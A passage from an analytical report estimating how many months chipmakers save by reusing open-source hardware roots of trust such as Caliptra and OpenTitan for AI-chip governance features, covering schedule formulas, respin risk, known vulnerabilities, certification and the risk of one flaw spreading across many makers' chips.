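The assumed nine months for integration is plausible. Axiado planned to demonstrate its server control chip with Caliptra in October 2023, a year after Caliptra's founders announced the block, and to launch the chip in 2024. Axiado must have started with unfinished code, and a newcomer without Axiado's surrounding hardware should expect to take longer.

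The 36-month figure for the rest of the chip may be too high. It comes from NAND Research, an analyst firm, which gives three years as an upper figure for processor development and probably counts the time to working silicon, which comes after tape-out. A smaller A would increase the saving, but only until the rest of the chip is ready before the integrated block and its governance logic. Beyond that point, the saving stays at R − I, which is 39 months in the slow example.

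The saving also depends on the order of work. Engineers could write much of the governance logic against a specification or an FPGA version of the root of trust before its design is finished. If they could write all of it in parallel with that design, the saving would fall to 12 months. Most projects would probably be somewhere between that and the strict sequence in the formula.

### What others say reuse saves

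Published estimates of the time saved by using ready-made blocks are mostly under 24 months. Arm, which licenses processor designs, says its pre-integrated computing subsystems have cut customers' time to first silicon by up to 12 months. These subsystems contain a chip's main processor cores, which are more likely than a root of trust to delay a project. Arm also says that one customer saved over 80 engineering years and that another went from an idea to a running chip in 13 months. Spread over 13 months, 80 engineering years is the work of about 74 people. Arm sells these subsystems, so its figures are probably best cases.

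Serge Leef, a program manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, said that designing a modern chip could take six to nine months, and twice as long if it had to be secure (DARPA, 2019). By that estimate, security adds six to nine months, and a ready-made block could save at most that much. DARPA (2020) announced the goal of cutting the time from architecture to security-hardened RTL from one year to one week. With R at 12 months and the other inputs unchanged, reuse would save nothing.

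Leef was describing the much simpler chips in connected devices and promoting a program to speed up their design. Still, these figures suggest 48 months is unusually long for developing a root of trust, and a company designing its own could skip much of OpenTitan's one-time work.

Suppliers of roots of trust are less specific about the time saved. Business Weekly's *Adopting secure hardware now easier, faster and more affordable, lowRISC reveals* (2026) reports that lowRISC expects its new OpenTitan membership tiers to shorten integration, production and certification, but does not say by how many months.

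### Four situations

A new entrant with no root of trust could save the most time. If its own design would take 48 months, reuse would save 24. But a start-up needs only enough of a root of trust for one chip, so its design might be closer in size to the first Caliptra and take less time. It could also license a proprietary block from a company such as Rambus. Compared with that option, OpenTitan or Caliptra would save it little time, because the integration times are perhaps similar.

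A large maker that already has a root of trust would save no time in most projects. If it needed six months to update its own design, it would finish the governance logic after 18 months, compared with 21 months if it spent nine integrating Caliptra. The rest of the chip would take longer in both cases. If the new chip were a minor revision that took only 18 months, switching to Caliptra would delay it by three months. AMD, which has its own security processor, probably gained no time from Caliptra either.

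For a chip that already contains Caliptra, R, I and A are already complete. A feature that needs only firmware would be ready after the 12 months assumed for V, while a new chip would take 36 months plus fabrication. This saves at least 24 months, and the feature would also reach chips already in use if their owners installed it. One feature that might qualify is offline licensing through firmware, which Petrie proposed in 2024 and Petrie and Aarne cite. However, any adequate root of trust already in the chip would provide the same benefit, including the ones Nvidia builds into its accelerators. The benefit is also limited to features that rely on what the chip's circuits can already measure or control.

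The fourth situation is a rule that arrives after RTL freeze, when the rest of the chip is essentially finished. Reuse would save the maximum of 39 months, because a company would need 21 months with a ready-made block and 60 months starting from nothing. But hardly any company would hold a finished accelerator for 21 months. It would sell the chip where the rule didn't apply, ask for an exemption, or leave the feature for the next generation. DARPA's 2019 statement describes adding security to a chip after design as "nearly impossible".

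A separate device may be the better option in that case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* estimates a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. For new chips with stronger security, it estimates two to five years, including the time until they make up most of the stock. An added processor can also be much slower than the AI chip it monitors. A company could buy Earl Grey as a finished chip for part of this job and would have no RTL to integrate, but it would still have to develop the enclosure and the monitoring system.

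### The chance of a respin

The formula stops at tape-out, but a faulty root of trust can also delay a chip afterwards. If p is the probability that it forces a respin and d is the length of the delay, the expected delay is p × d. Reuse changes the probability from p₀ to p₁, so

expected saving = (p₀ − p₁) × d.

Unlike time saved on the design, time saved by avoiding a respin can't be lost waiting for the rest of the chip. But the saving is small. If a respin takes eight months, as Earl Grey's did, reuse would have to lower the probability of one by 12.5 percentage points to save one month on average, and by 37.5 points to save three.

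The Siemens surveys suggest that such large reductions are unlikely. If 95% of chips need another version and security flaws contribute to 10% of respins, about 9.5% of chips have a respin that involves a security flaw. Preventing all of these respins would save an average of 0.76 months per chip, or about three weeks. This estimate is rough because it combines survey results from 2026 and 2020.

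It is also too high because most of these chips have other faults that would force a respin anyway, and engineers can correct the root of trust in the same respin. Suppose a new entrant's own design had a 40% chance of needing a respin and a reused one had 10%. Reuse would then save an expected 2.4 months if nothing else went wrong. If other faults independently forced a respin 90% of the time, the expected saving would fall to a tenth of that, or about a week. A flaw that engineers discover only after the respin is more serious, because correcting it takes another one.

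Reducing respins through reuse therefore matters more when each one is very expensive or slow. If a respin made a company miss a two-year product cycle, a 12.5-point reduction in the chance of a respin would save three months on average, provided no other fault would have caused the same delay.

### Whether the block is sound

These savings all assume that the ready-made block works, but reviewers have found many bugs in Caliptra and OpenTitan. One from August 2026 would be particularly harmful to governance. According to *NVD's CVE-2026-11835 Detail (2026)*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's boot ROM don't properly check where new firmware is stored during an update in subsystem mode. Compromised firmware on the second processor, the MCU, can therefore replace the new firmware after Caliptra verifies it but before Caliptra loads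 it. The signed attestation report still contains the digest of the approved version.

An inspector would therefore receive a valid report about firmware that wasn't running. The Caliptra project rates the flaw's severity as medium (5.6 out of 10) because an attacker must first take over the MCU and have access to unprotected memory. But the MCU runs the chipmaker's code, so a chipmaker helping its government to cheat might already meet the first condition.

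A company writing its own boot ROM could make the same mistake, and fewer people would be looking for it, so this doesn't make a new design the safer choice. Companies still designing a chip can use a corrected ROM. They should include time for late fixes in I. The example above leaves 15 months for this before the saving starts to shrink.

### Whether it fits the chip

Integrators have to fit either design to their own chip by adding the physical parts the design lacks, and Earl Grey also needs new connections to a host, as Ciani and colleagues found.

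A poor fit doesn't delay the chip as long as the rest of the chip takes longer to develop. The company would still lose much of the labor saving, and extra months of integration could delay a project with a short schedule. Fit should improve as more companies build the blocks into chips. lowRISC told Business Weekly in January 2026 that Darjeeling, OpenTitan's embeddable version, had gone into commercial production devices, though the article doesn't name one.

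### Whether review can be skipped

The main reason to re-examine a laboratory-approved block in every chip is that earlier reviews can miss serious flaws. *ROCA*, by the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, describes a flaw in how a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated RSA keys. Chips with the flaw had held certificates under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria since at least 2012, five years before the researchers disclosed it.

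Approval can also become outdated. EUCLEAK, another Infineon flaw, lets an attacker with physical access extract a secret signing key. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security office had to be certified again because they met the criteria only with updated software.

A second review may not have to start from zero. *Implementing Secure Applications* proposes certifying a security block in advance, so that the evidence can be used to certify the host chip under several schemes. This could work for the unchanged code, but not for the parts that differ from chip to chip, such as the noise source.

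### Whether the governance part is small

Reusing a ready-made root of trust looks worthwhile for a small governance feature, because the root of trust is then most of the security work. It is a smaller share of that work in more ambitious proposals, such as the guarantee processor and tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie and colleagues want.

A longer V doesn't reduce the saving in the formula. If the governance logic took 48 months, the slow example would take 96 months without reuse and 57 with it. Reuse would save 39 months, but the chip would still need almost five years. The enclosure is a different matter, because engineers can develop it in parallel. Calling its development time E gives

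saving = max(R + V, A, E) − max(I + V, A, E).

In the slow example, the saving falls from 24 months to 12 if E is 48 months, and to zero if E is 60 months. CNAS expects tamper protection to be the hardest part of secure governance chips, so the saving could easily shrink in this way.

The best reply is to start with features that don't need all of this. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. A basic location check or license could use a ready-made root of trust while work on the enclosure continues, as long as nobody relies on it for protection against an owner who can open the chip.

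### One flaw in many chips

If many companies use the same block, one flaw can affect all their chips. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, compared widespread software to a single crop that needs ever more pesticide and surveillance. The Infineon flaws are close precedents in security hardware. One was in a key-generation library used in products from many makers. NinjaLab, which discovered EUCLEAK, says every Infineon security microcontroller running the library with that flaw is vulnerable, though it did not test the attack on every product. Infineon's chips are proprietary, so buying a closed block from a popular supplier carries the same risk.

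Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, accepts the argument but points out three weaknesses: systems that share software differ in other ways, diversity is expensive, and two varieties are little better than one. The first applies to the August 2026 flaw in Caliptra, which an attacker can exploit only in chips that leave certain memory unprotected. The third applies to using OpenTitan as an alternative to Caliptra, because Caliptra's second generation took its fuse and life-cycle controllers from OpenTitan, and a flaw in those could affect both.

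A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose four makers have equal market shares, and each design has an independent 20% chance of a serious flaw:

| | Four separate designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| At least one maker's chips are flawed | 59% | 20% |
| All four makers' chips are flawed | 0.16% | 20% |
| Average share of chips with a flaw | 20% | 20% |

Whether shared or separate designs are better depends on how a cheater would behave. A cheater who can choose among suppliers will buy the chip with the weakest protection, so separate designs give them more opportunities. But if all the chips fail at once, inspectors lose every source of reliable reports. Sharing also lowers all three figures in the right-hand column if it makes the common design better. Google's Partha Ranganathan gave this reason for Caliptra in the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust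 into every chip*, saying that the community could harden one block together.

Sharing an audit mainly saves labor. If ten integrators each commissioned a 30-person-day review like NCC Group's, they would spend 300 person-days in total, but the reviews probably wouldn't delay their chips because they could run alongside other work. Automated searches are also easy to share. MacDonald and colleagues can add a project to MJOLNIR with only four configuration files, and every company that uses the code unmodified can benefit from the results.

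A shared fix takes longer to reach chips in use. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7328*, on another Caliptra flaw, says each integrator has to rebuild its firmware with the correction and re-sign it. After the Infineon key-generation flaw, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to security flaws, told users to ask their device's maker for an update, replace the device or generate new keys. If a flaw were in the boot ROM or RTL, all the companies with affected designs might need respins at the same time and could end up waiting for the same factories.
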